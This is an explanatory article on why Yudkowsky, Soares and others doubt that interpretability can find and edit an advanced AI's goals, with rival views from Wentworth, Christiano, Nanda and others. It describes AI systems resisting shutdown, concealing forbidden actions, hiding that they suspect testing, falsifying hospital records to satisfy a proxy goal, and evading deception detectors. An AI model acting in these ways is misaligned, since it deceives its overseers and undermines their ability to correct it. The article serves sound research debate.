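# Why Yudkowsky, Soares and others doubt that interpretability can find and edit an advanced AI's goals

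## What do Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies doubt about interpretability?

Interpretability research examines a neural network's internal numbers to explain what the network computes. Many people who work on AI safety hope that it will one day let them work out what a very capable AI is pursuing and change that if it is the wrong thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known doubters. They think the research is well worth doing, but they doubt that it will, on its own, let people control the goals of an AI smarter than humans.

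Yudkowsky founded the non-profit MIRI in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's own account, its researchers worked between 2013 and 2018 on foundational mathematical problems relevant to alignment, which means an AI pursuing what its developers intend. Soares, its president, previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to his biography at the podcast Clearer Thinking. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI far smarter than people.

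### Reading a goal, then changing it

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets some of the numbers in it, called weights, which determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The others, called activations, are intermediate results that the network computes as it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next.

The primer *Understanding AI* describes training as a loop of steps. The network makes a prediction with its current weights, and a formula called the loss function scores how wrong it was. A backward pass then calculates which way and how far to adjust each weight to improve the score, and a procedure called gradient descent makes the adjustments. The loop repeats over a huge amount of data. No programmer chooses a weight or types in a goal. In *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and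 Soares call modern AIs "grown rather than crafted". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and is far more hopeful about interpretability, uses much the same image in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

The disputed hope is that researchers could read an advanced AI's goal and then change it. They might change it by steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights as they are, or by model editing, which changes chosen weights directly. The most ambitious method is retargeting, which would replace the goal that the AI's planning works towards but keep its skills.

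Developers can also take the easier option of discarding the network instead of editing it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of conversations with one of the field's founders, gives this as the first benefit of interpretability and calls it a "mulligan", after the golfer's free second shot. Developers check what the AI has learned before they release it, and start again if it has learned something dangerous. The check is only dependable if the AI is not actively trying to fool the tools.

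### Noticing a fault and removing it

Yudkowsky set out his objections in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list hosted by MIRI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human or greater ability across most tasks.) In point 25, he writes that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" that make up a neural network, and that a graph of the network's attention doesn't help anyone find out whether it is planning to kill people.

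In point 26, Yudkowsky argues that understanding an AI would not be enough, even if researchers managed it while the AI was still too weak to be dangerous and saw that it was planning to kill them. In his example, DeepMind then refuses to run the system, and Facebook's AI lab destroys the world two years later. Knowing that a medium-strength system has such a plan does not tell anyone how to build a high-strength system that lacks one.

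That point combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is a forecast that somebody else will go ahead. If governments or companies could agree to stop whenever a reading revealed such a plan, the reading would be very valuable, but no experiment on a neural network can settle whether they would agree. The second claim is technical and concerns the mulligan. Developers who discard a bad network and train another in the same way have no particular reason to expect a better one. If they instead penalize the bad thoughts during training, Yudkowsky argues in his point 27 that the training will partly produce better thoughts and partly produce bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

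Yudkowsky thinks that with a century of work and unlimited retries, people would probably find simple methods that hold up. He doubts that they will have them in time for the first AI so dangerous that there would be no second attempt.

In several parts of the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish noticing a fault in an AI from removing it. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they point out that interpretability researchers mostly study activations, which bear on what an AI is thinking, and much less often study the weights, which bear on why it thinks it. They also say that being able to read an AI's mind does not automatically let anyone change it as they like. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives the example of a company that asks an AI to do alignment research and notices that its proposals are flawed in ways that favour the AI. The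 company can reject each flawed proposal and ask for another, but this process stops when the developers can no longer spot a flaw, which may happen well before the flaws are gone.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* contains the supplement's longest illustration, the story of OceanGate, a company that took tourists down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them in response to critics. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the gauges registered a permanent change in the hull. The company made several more deep dives before the vessel imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

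The OceanGate comparison supports their argument a little less well than they suggest, because OceanGate had a remedy, which was to stop diving. But its staff had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls good enough for them to recognise this reading as an emergency, and AI researchers have a similar problem. A researcher who finds an odd pattern in a network's activations has no established theory of which patterns are dangerous, or of how they will change as the AI grows more capable.

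### Soares's three conditions

Soares gave the most precise version of the doubt in July 2022, in a post about why various alignment plans seemed to him to miss the central problem. He wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he was probably getting some of them wrong. One is Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. The imaginary Nanda asks only what happens if we get a lot of interpretability.

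That would be great, Soares replies, but it solves the hard problems only if three things all turn out to be true.

Soares argues that interpretability tools must keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's capabilities carry over to situations far from its training but its alignment does not. He imagines a scientist scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. The scientist successfully decodes the visual cortex, but then one species invents language and starts to reason about topology, and the scanner is of little use. If this happens with AI, developers will lose the ability to see what the system is doing just when its goals begin to matter.

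The AI's architecture must also be unusually easy to aim at a concept people choose. Even if people could read the AI's mind perfectly, they would have no obvious place to change its goal unless it had something like a goal slot, a single, separate part that holds the goal and that the rest of the mind serves.

The tools must also give people a deep enough understanding of this alien mind to aim it. Even if researchers can find the right concept and there is somewhere to put it, they still have to know which numbers to change and what the whole system will do afterwards. And they have to work this out quickly, because Soares is thinking of the time that remains once the first such AI exists.

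He is sceptical of all three and puts no numbers on them. The following numbers are invented, purely to show how the conditions combine. Say there is a 40% chance that the tools keep working, a 30% chance, given working tools, that the architecture can be aimed, and a 50% chance, given both, that the understanding runs deep enough. Then

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6%, although none of the three looked hopeless by itself. Now let interpretability research succeed completely, so that the 40% and the 50% both become 100%. The answer rises to 30% and sticks there. The remaining number depends on what sort of mind training happens to produce, and better reading does not change that.

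Multiplying the three figures as though they were unrelated can also make the estimate too pessimistic. Tools that could follow an AI's hardest concepts would probably provide a good deal of understanding. If working tools raised the last figure from 50% to 90%, the product would nearly double, to about 11%.

### Support for the research

Despite these doubts, Soares writes in the same reply, "I full-throatedly endorse humanity putting more effort into interpretability." He expects the tools to help even if they fall well short of his three conditions, as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that nobody has yet. He thinks the field aims too low, because he sees few people trying to understand minds well enough to rebuild one in time.

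Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, goes further in an exchange that Soares reproduces there. Replying to another researcher's proposal, Bensinger calls understandability, or interpretability, the field's "big bottleneck". Soares says he likes the response.

In the supplement, too, Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability but think it has far to go. They recall in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that they once told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to do so. They also guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it would need to be. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration in late 2024 by the research lab Transluce, whose staff had asked a small model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and the model chose 9.11. The staff found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates, the September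 11 attacks and Bible verses. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded hard because he had never before seen anyone debug a model's thought directly, but he also reflected that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) asked researchers to keep their work private only insofar as it could significantly advance what AIs can do. He thought the field was not close to such findings, and he wanted it to grow, which closing it early would hinder. But he expected interpretability research to produce serious capability gains before it was good enough to matter for safety, so researchers would have to start keeping work private before then. In the meantime, he favoured a network of researchers across organizations who would share freely among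 themselves and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

### Sceptics outside MIRI

Other critics share some of these doubts but give different advice. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that researchers would do better with some other method for nearly every safety purpose. He thought using interpretability to catch a deceptive AI was out of reach. He also rejected the idea of listing all of a model's features (roughly, patterns in the network that stand for concepts) and checking them for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognizing guns.

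Segerie's main objection was that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability, whereas MIRI's writers wanted the field to grow. He believed that work on coordination between companies and governments would do more good, because enough coordination could keep people safe and no amount of interpretability could. He was more favorable than MIRI's writers to retargeting, which he called a promising quest, with difficulties.

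He later reviewed his own post claim by claim and decided that "out of reach" had been a little too strong. New tools for separating a network's activations into features had worked much better than he expected, and he had been overconfident in treating controlling a model through its internals as just another kind of prompting. He still could not name a case where mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reconstruct a network's workings from its small parts, beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

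In reply to Segerie, Richard Ngo objected that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough beforehand, any more than early students of electricity could, and that interpretability is the best available route to a principled account of how neural networks work. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Segerie that mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He proposed a test for such success: researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it so well that an AI rebuilt from such explanations would perform as if it had received 90% of the original's training. He estimated that the explanation of a model with a trillion weights would fill at least 200,000 pages, and in 2023 he judged the field very far from meeting this test. Soares's third condition seems to require a similar level of understanding.

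In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) suspects that interpretability attracts talent and money partly because it helps AI companies find inefficiencies in their models and build stronger ones. The analogy is with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Plex suspects that this was partly because landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Soares also sees a danger that interpretability will help companies build stronger AI, but he places it mostly in the future and wants more people in the field, whereas plex thinks the field already takes a disproportionate share of the effort. The post's evidence is thin, resting largely on one network design whose inventors had used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it. Segerie made a similar charge in 2023 but mostly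 withdrew it in his review, because interpretability had not yet boosted capabilities by much.

### Three doubts about the AIs themselves

Their arguments about publishing, careers and rival companies depend on how people behave. The rest of their case is about the AIs and consists of three doubts, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies doubt that an advanced AI would contain a goal that people could find, recognize and edit. They also doubt that an edit would last. Researchers might successfully replace a goal in a weak system, but the change might not survive as the system became more capable.

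The remaining doubt is whether researchers can learn much about the most capable AIs from toy systems, the small models and simple environments they build for study. Yudkowsky expects that training a dangerous behaviour out of an AI in a toy setting will produce local patches that are almost certain to break in a superintelligence. A milder version of this problem has already appeared in attempts to read what a network represents. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how researchers identified a combination of neurons that represented "God" in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. Researchers were optimistic, and tens of millions of dollars followed, but by 2024 or 2025 they were confused again.

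## Would an advanced AI contain a goal that people could find?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the most direct plan for changing an AI's goal, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he complains that many alignment proposals describe an elaborate scheme and then add that it would work better with great interpretability tools. He argues that with tools that good, researchers could skip the scheme and set the AI's goal themselves.

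The plan assumes that the AI solves problems by running a general search, a procedure that takes a goal as its input and looks for a way to achieve it. If someone changes the goal, the same procedure looks for a way to achieve the new one. The plan also assumes that human concepts exist inside the AI in a recognisable form. Wentworth expects this because he thinks some ways of dividing the world into concepts work far better than others, so very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions.

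If both assumptions hold, researchers would look inside the AI for its concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. They would then find the search and connect that concept to its goal input. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that an AI may pursue something other than the target its developers trained it on, though the developers would still have to choose a good target.

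Wentworth would not want to try this on a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He also thinks researchers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal language, since they wouldn't find it there ready-made, and retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only half-formed.

### Skills that belong to the old goal

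Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that he doesn't expect the AIs that matter to work like this, because searching takes too much computation. A model that can do 10^15 calculations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in the rules of thumb that propose those plans. If they were all proposed to serve the old goal, giving the model a new goal to rank them by won't help much.

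The discussion turned to A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes, which makes the objection easy to work through. For every cell n on a map, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. The estimate is called a heuristic. A* always expands the cell with the lowest f next, which means that it looks at that cell's neighbours.

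Suppose A* has to find a path from (0,0) to (10,0) on a grid with no walls, where each step goes up, down, left or right. A good heuristic here is the Manhattan distance, |x − 10| + |y|, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows left to cross. With it, A* searches straight along the row and expands 10 cells before it reaches the goal.

Now suppose somebody moves the goal to (0,10) but leaves the heuristic unchanged. The new goal is 10 steps from the start, but the old heuristic estimates that 20 steps remain from there, so its f is 30. A* must first expand all 371 cells with an f below 30. The table shows how many cells A* expands before the new goal if it breaks ties in the goal's favour. The last column is for the case where both goals are 100 steps from the start.

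| Heuristic | Goal 10 steps away | Goal 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Right one for the new goal | 10 | 100 |
| None (h = 0) | 181 | 19,801 |
| Left over from the old goal | 371 | 39,701 |

The leftover heuristic is about twice as bad as having none. The search still finds a shortest route to the new goal, so in one sense the retargeting worked. But retargeting is meant to keep the AI's skills, and most of the skill here was in the heuristic.

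Wentworth answered that a general search can generate its own new heuristics. One way is relaxation, dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a usable estimate of the distance to any goal. On the grid, the number of cells the edited search expands depends on how the AI stores its heuristic. It expands 10 if the AI has learned the rule "count the columns and rows to the goal", but 371 if the AI has memorised a table of distances to (10,0).

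Another commenter thought that training would favour the memorised kind, and gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search but is fast because of heuristics that only help it judge who will win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to discard those heuristics, along with its tables of solved endgames. Others replied that they were worried about an AI that is dangerous because it can do almost anything, not about specialised programs, and that such an AI must be able to take on unfamiliar goals. As an example of this ability, Wentworth pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He conceded that most people rarely use it and act mostly out of habit.

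Wentworth and Shah ended up closer to agreement than they began. A general search would call itself to solve smaller problems, and Wentworth wanted to retarget only the outermost call, which the other calls support. Shah found that design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely fitted to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor part.

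### Soares's dilemma

Wentworth had suggested that an AI without a general search might not be very dangerous. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be dangerous even though they will have no tidy search or goal slot. In 2023 he wrote a short post to correct readers who thought he expected a tidy structure. He said that the first minds people build will by default be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" of makeshift parts that conflict with one another. In his view, what such a mind ends up doing will depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves those conflicts.

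Soares thinks that a full superintelligence will at least behave as though it has one particular goal. He guesses that its internal design will be clean too, though without a single point where the goal could fail. So in his view, researchers have no goal slot to edit early on, and although there may be something like one later, by then "it's not letting you touch it".

An example from the discussion under his post helps show why the early stage is awkward. Imagine an AI that tries to make lots of watery-looking stuff, and then discovers that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form of it. It might decide that it only ever liked heavy water, split its resources 90 to 10 between the two, or spend them undoing its own work. Researchers who read its mind perfectly before the discovery would find an interest in water but no answer to which kind, because the goal that eventually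 matters would not exist yet.

There may be a usable period when an AI's goals have settled enough to read but it cannot yet hide or defend them. Soares describes the stages before and after this period but gives no reason why it must be short. He also does not discuss in that post the advantage developers have because they hold the weights as a file. They can stop the AI and edit a copy, which cannot resist while it isn't running. An AI can prevent this only once it can deceive its developers or get copies of itself out of their reach. Wentworth's advice to keep retargeting during training is an attempt to use the period before the AI can do so.

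But reflecting on its own aims may both make an AI tidy and lead it to see a reason to protect them. If so, the period when its goals are readable and it is still honest about them could be very short. Some AIs that aren't tidy have already tried to conceal things. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and other systems have attempted to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Covering up a forbidden action during a task is very different from protecting a goal from being edited, but it suggests that developers shouldn't count on AIs staying honest until their goals are readable.

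### What training leaves inside

Developers might avoid having to search for a goal if they could train the right one in from the start and use interpretability only to confirm that it is there. In two points of *AGI Ruin*, a list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that this is hard.

In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on a target, even very hard and on an exact formula, does not create a copy of that target inside the AI that it keeps pursuing in new situations. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they passed on, yet people ended up wanting many other things and invented contraception. In point 17 he makes the more general claim that nobody has a systematic way to put a chosen inner property into an AI or verify that it is there. Developers can only score what the AI does, and an AI that is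 deliberately fooling them can do the same things as an honest one.

Evolution is a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and natural selection could not look inside a brain and correct it. If point 16 is right, developers cannot infer the goal from the training, which is a reason to want interpretability. Interpretability would instead have to overturn point 17, which describes the methods of 2022, so new methods could make it out of date.

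### Would people recognize the concepts?

In point 33, which concerns the assumption of natural abstractions, Yudkowsky writes that an AI's thoughts are not made of the concepts people use and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that even if researchers could see what the numbers in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, represented, very little of it would translate into human thinking.

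Wentworth sees this as the core of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In 2024 he wrote that if he stopped believing in natural abstractions, he would roughly share Yudkowsky's view of AI. Yudkowsky's reply was milder than point 33. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected the match with human concepts to be worse for concepts about acting on the world, and worst for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort might sort problems by how they respond to seven different kinds of method, and have no category that matches the human one.

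Yudkowsky objects that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. These are among the concepts researchers would most like to wire into the goal input. Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. But he wants to use the first strong AIs for hard science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts, and he had come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective.

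Yudkowsky guessed that his larger dispute with Wentworth was about whether ordinary training could reliably point an AI at a target, even if the AI had the right concept. But Wentworth said that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either, and that his hopes rest on techniques like retargeting. An AI that is good at predicting people probably needs some internal model of what they value. But it can model those values without caring about them, just as a salesman can know what a customer wants without caring whether the customer gets it.

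Yudkowsky has also offered a public test of how much researchers can decode. His question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, begins *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, and asks about patterns in large language models that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Decoding some of the machinery that lets a model do what older programs couldn't, such as talk like a person, would count. Results like ROME, a method that edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, don't count, because programmers could write down such facts decades ago. A map of spatial coordinates inside a model wouldn't count either, nor would any statistical method known in 2006.

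A copy of the market page from 9 May 2026 shows the chance of success at 26%. Yudkowsky judges the outcome himself, so traders have to predict his verdict as well as the science. The bet is also only loosely related to goals. An AI's goal could be something that researchers in 2006 would have recognized, like winning a game, and people could find it without decoding anything new.

### What interpretability researchers report

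Some of the best support for the sceptics comes from interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI, since an AI can presumably fake its words more easily than its thoughts. In May 2025 he wrote that he had changed his mind. The tools for reading an AI's thoughts have deep flaws. They miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the tools' explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd special-case rules alongside their cleaner parts.

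Nanda thinks the hardest problem is proving that something is absent. If researchers look for deception and find none, they don't know whether it is absent or they missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. He doubts that any current line of research, including testing behaviour from the outside, will give high reliability against a superintelligence. He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, summarises his hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. That would be very useful for monitoring an AI but less useful for retargeting one, because the editor needs one particular concept and the one place to put it.

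In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and would now choose practical problems on which they could measure success. They were disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that people can hopefully understand. But sparse autoencoders only approximate the original activations, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away. Near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach" to them.

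Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which had proven difficult, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Meanwhile, the need to look inside models is growing because newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Both teams' changes support Soares's doubt that people will understand these systems deeply enough to rebuild or aim them. Neither team said it had found concepts too alien to read.

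The most successful work since then counts against the strong form of point 33. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the description must have captured. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other means. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this type on its products, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

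This shouldn't work nearly so well if little in these models translated into human terms. But translations into English will tend to cover ideas that English has words for. Ideas that English has no words for would show up only in the part of the activation that the second copy fails to rebuild, which is where Yudkowsky would expect the reflective concepts to be.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, made a more sweeping challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately)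 have one main job, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a companion paper that November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

Critics soon objected. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. The 90% and the 0.01% probably measure different things. Somebody can know what activates each of a million neurons without knowing how they combine to produce a plan, and a goal might well exist only in the combination.

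In the most relevant experiments, researchers hide a goal in a model and others try to find it. Nanda and colleagues describe one where researchers gave a model a hidden goal through extra training, and colleagues who didn't know the goal practised extracting it. They list this as one of the tasks where sparse autoencoders proved useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

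So people can sometimes find a goal inside a language model, which you wouldn't expect from point 17. But these investigators had an easier job than Soares's dilemma allows, because somebody had deliberately planted one definite goal for them to find. If Soares is right about early minds, an AI that picked up its aims in ordinary training may not contain a definite goal.

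## Would an edited goal survive a rise in capability?

Suppose researchers find a goal inside an AI and replace it with a better one, and the AI then behaves well in every test they can think of. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the change would last. They expect an AI's skills to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. The "sharp left turn" is the point at which the skills still carry over but the alignment no longer does.

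In the June 2022 post that introduced his version of this argument, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind. It trains an AI in video games to pursue an objective that its staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions well, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields like physics and bioengineering without training in them. What it learned about weighing evidence still works, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down.

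Soares means that the AI reaches the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimps lack, not necessarily that it rewrites its own code.

### Why skills would carry over and goals would not

In point 21 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky distinguishes false beliefs from bad goals. A false belief makes an AI's predictions fail, and this can happen anywhere, but a bad goal causes nothing to go wrong from the AI's point of view. Training corrects a bad goal only if the goal leads to bad behaviour in a case that the developers score.

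Expected utility, a standard model of choice, shows why this matters. A utility function u gives each outcome o a number for how much the AI wants it. The AI multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome if it takes action a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o).

It then takes the action with the highest total.

A hypothetical AI chooses treatments in a hospital. Its utility function might give 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, or it might give 1 if the medical record shows a recovery and 0 otherwise. During training the records are always accurate, and the AI can only choose treatment A, which cures 80% of patients, or treatment B, which cures 60%. Later it becomes clever enough to falsify records. If it does this instead of treating the patient, the patient has a 10% chance of recovering, and the record has a 99% chance of showing a recovery.

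| Action | Expected utility if the AI wants recovery | Expected utility if the AI wants a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Treatment B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Falsify the record (only possible later) | 0.10 | 0.99 |

In training, the two versions of the AI make the same choices for the same totals, so no amount of training on those cases can tell them apart. Afterwards, one of them falsifies records. Its beliefs are still accurate, because it expected the record to look good 99% of the time and it did. If it had instead believed that treatment B cured 90% of patients, the results from a few dozen patients would have shown the mistake.

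Almost any experience can correct p, but only the training cases can correct u. Soares describes good reasoning as an "attractor well" because many different kinds of training push an AI towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but what the AI uses them for is a "free parameter". Yudkowsky adds in point 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why humans could walk on the Moon, and that alignment has no such core for training to find.

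Real language models show a mild version of the problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The alignment training alone did not determine the values, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the researchers could influence them by choosing suitable documents, so developers can do more to shape a model's values than score its behaviour in particular cases.

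### What would undo an edit

If an AI's goals are a free parameter, with nothing pulling them towards what people want, then nothing obviously pulls the AI away from a new goal once people have successfully installed it. A capable AI would even have a reason to protect the new goal, since it would be less likely to achieve that goal if somebody changed it again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need further arguments to show that an edit would fail.

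One argument concerns edits that make an AI accept human control. Whatever an AI wants, it can usually get more of it by staying switched on and gathering resources, so an edit that makes it accept shutdown conflicts with the rest of its planning. In point 24 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky compares this to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on problems like the ones in its training. But it can also calculate 2 × 222, or 4 × 111, and get 444. The better it gets at arithmetic, the more ways it has to find that the special case is wrong.

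This is a good argument against patching an AI while leaving its other goals the same. It is weaker against retargeting, because the AI's planning would then serve the new goal. But retargeting requires an AI with a place where a new goal can be inserted.

Yudkowsky also argues that researchers cannot rehearse the choices that matter most. He writes in point 14 that an AI only seriously considers overpowering its developers when it expects to succeed, and that by then it is too late to experiment. Researchers can imitate that choice in a toy system, but he expects training there to produce local patches that don't fit together. In the hospital, for example, they might train the AI never to alter the database, and later find that it had talked a doctor into altering it.

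In point 13, Yudkowsky guesses that around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after the problem of it deceiving its developers. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, found this misleading in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He pointed out that researchers can study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, the later problems hardly affect the outcome, and if they do, they can go on to study those problems.

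### Reading an AI as it changes

In his survey of other people's alignment plans, Soares gives two reasons to doubt that developers could watch an AI's goals as it improves and repair any damage to them.

An AI's new skills may not come from gradient descent. Modern humans gained many of their abilities from culture and textbooks, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. If an AI likewise builds on its own discoveries, its developers may have no easy way to train out the bad behaviour that comes with them.

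Its new concepts may also be unreadable, like the topology in his story of the brain scanner. A tool that could follow them would need to be very capable itself, and Soares asks how anyone would keep such a tool's reports honest. This question has since become more practical, because the tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to put activations into words are copies of the model they describe. This may help the tools keep up as the model becomes more capable, but if the model has started to deceive people, a copy of it may do the same.

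Yudkowsky argues in point 27 that training an AI against such a tool makes the problem worse. Suppose a detector recognises nine of the ten ways an AI might think about deceiving its developers. Training against the detector penalises those nine but not the tenth. If the detector then finds nothing, the AI may have stopped thinking about deception, or it may still be doing so in the one way the detector misses.

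Christiano replies that Yudkowsky tends to object to particular ways of using interpretability in training, whereas future researchers can choose whichever way turns out to work. He thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and doesn't know the field well, though he agrees that the work is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it.

### The analogy with evolution

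Soares's main evidence for the sharp left turn is also human evolution. Hunger helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but when their descendants came to understand genetic fitness, they didn't start eating for its sake. Yudkowsky adds in point 15 that human behavior diverged from genetic fitness late. He says farming didn't cause the break, but a later burst of new technology made many old assumptions fail at about the same time.

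Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what an AI learns. If humans had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely behave that way across the range of things humans do today. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

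*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent to dog breeding. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The post argues that gradient descent should do even better because it adjusts every weight directly, whereas a breeder has to wait for a lucky mutation. But the post also concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who loved them more.

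One reply on the sceptics' side is that selection only shapes what the selector can see. Tigers can be bright orange in a green jungle because deer have trouble telling orange from green. Developers likewise don't know which of an AI's traits they are failing to see. This is a reason to doubt that breeding an AI for good behaviour would work, and also a reason to want interpretability, which might reveal more of those traits.

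Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution could only adjust the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network, so they compare it to learning in a brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Yudkowsky expected objections like this and answered in point 15 that evolution is the only case we have of an optimization process producing general intelligence. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2022, because gradient descent has since produced AIs with very broad skills.

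Even the speed of human progress may have had causes peculiar to evolution. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that animals lose most of what they learn when each generation dies. Humans avoided this by passing on ideas, and language models already learn from everything people have written, so he doesn't expect a similar jump in their capabilities.

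### Inventions that change the situation

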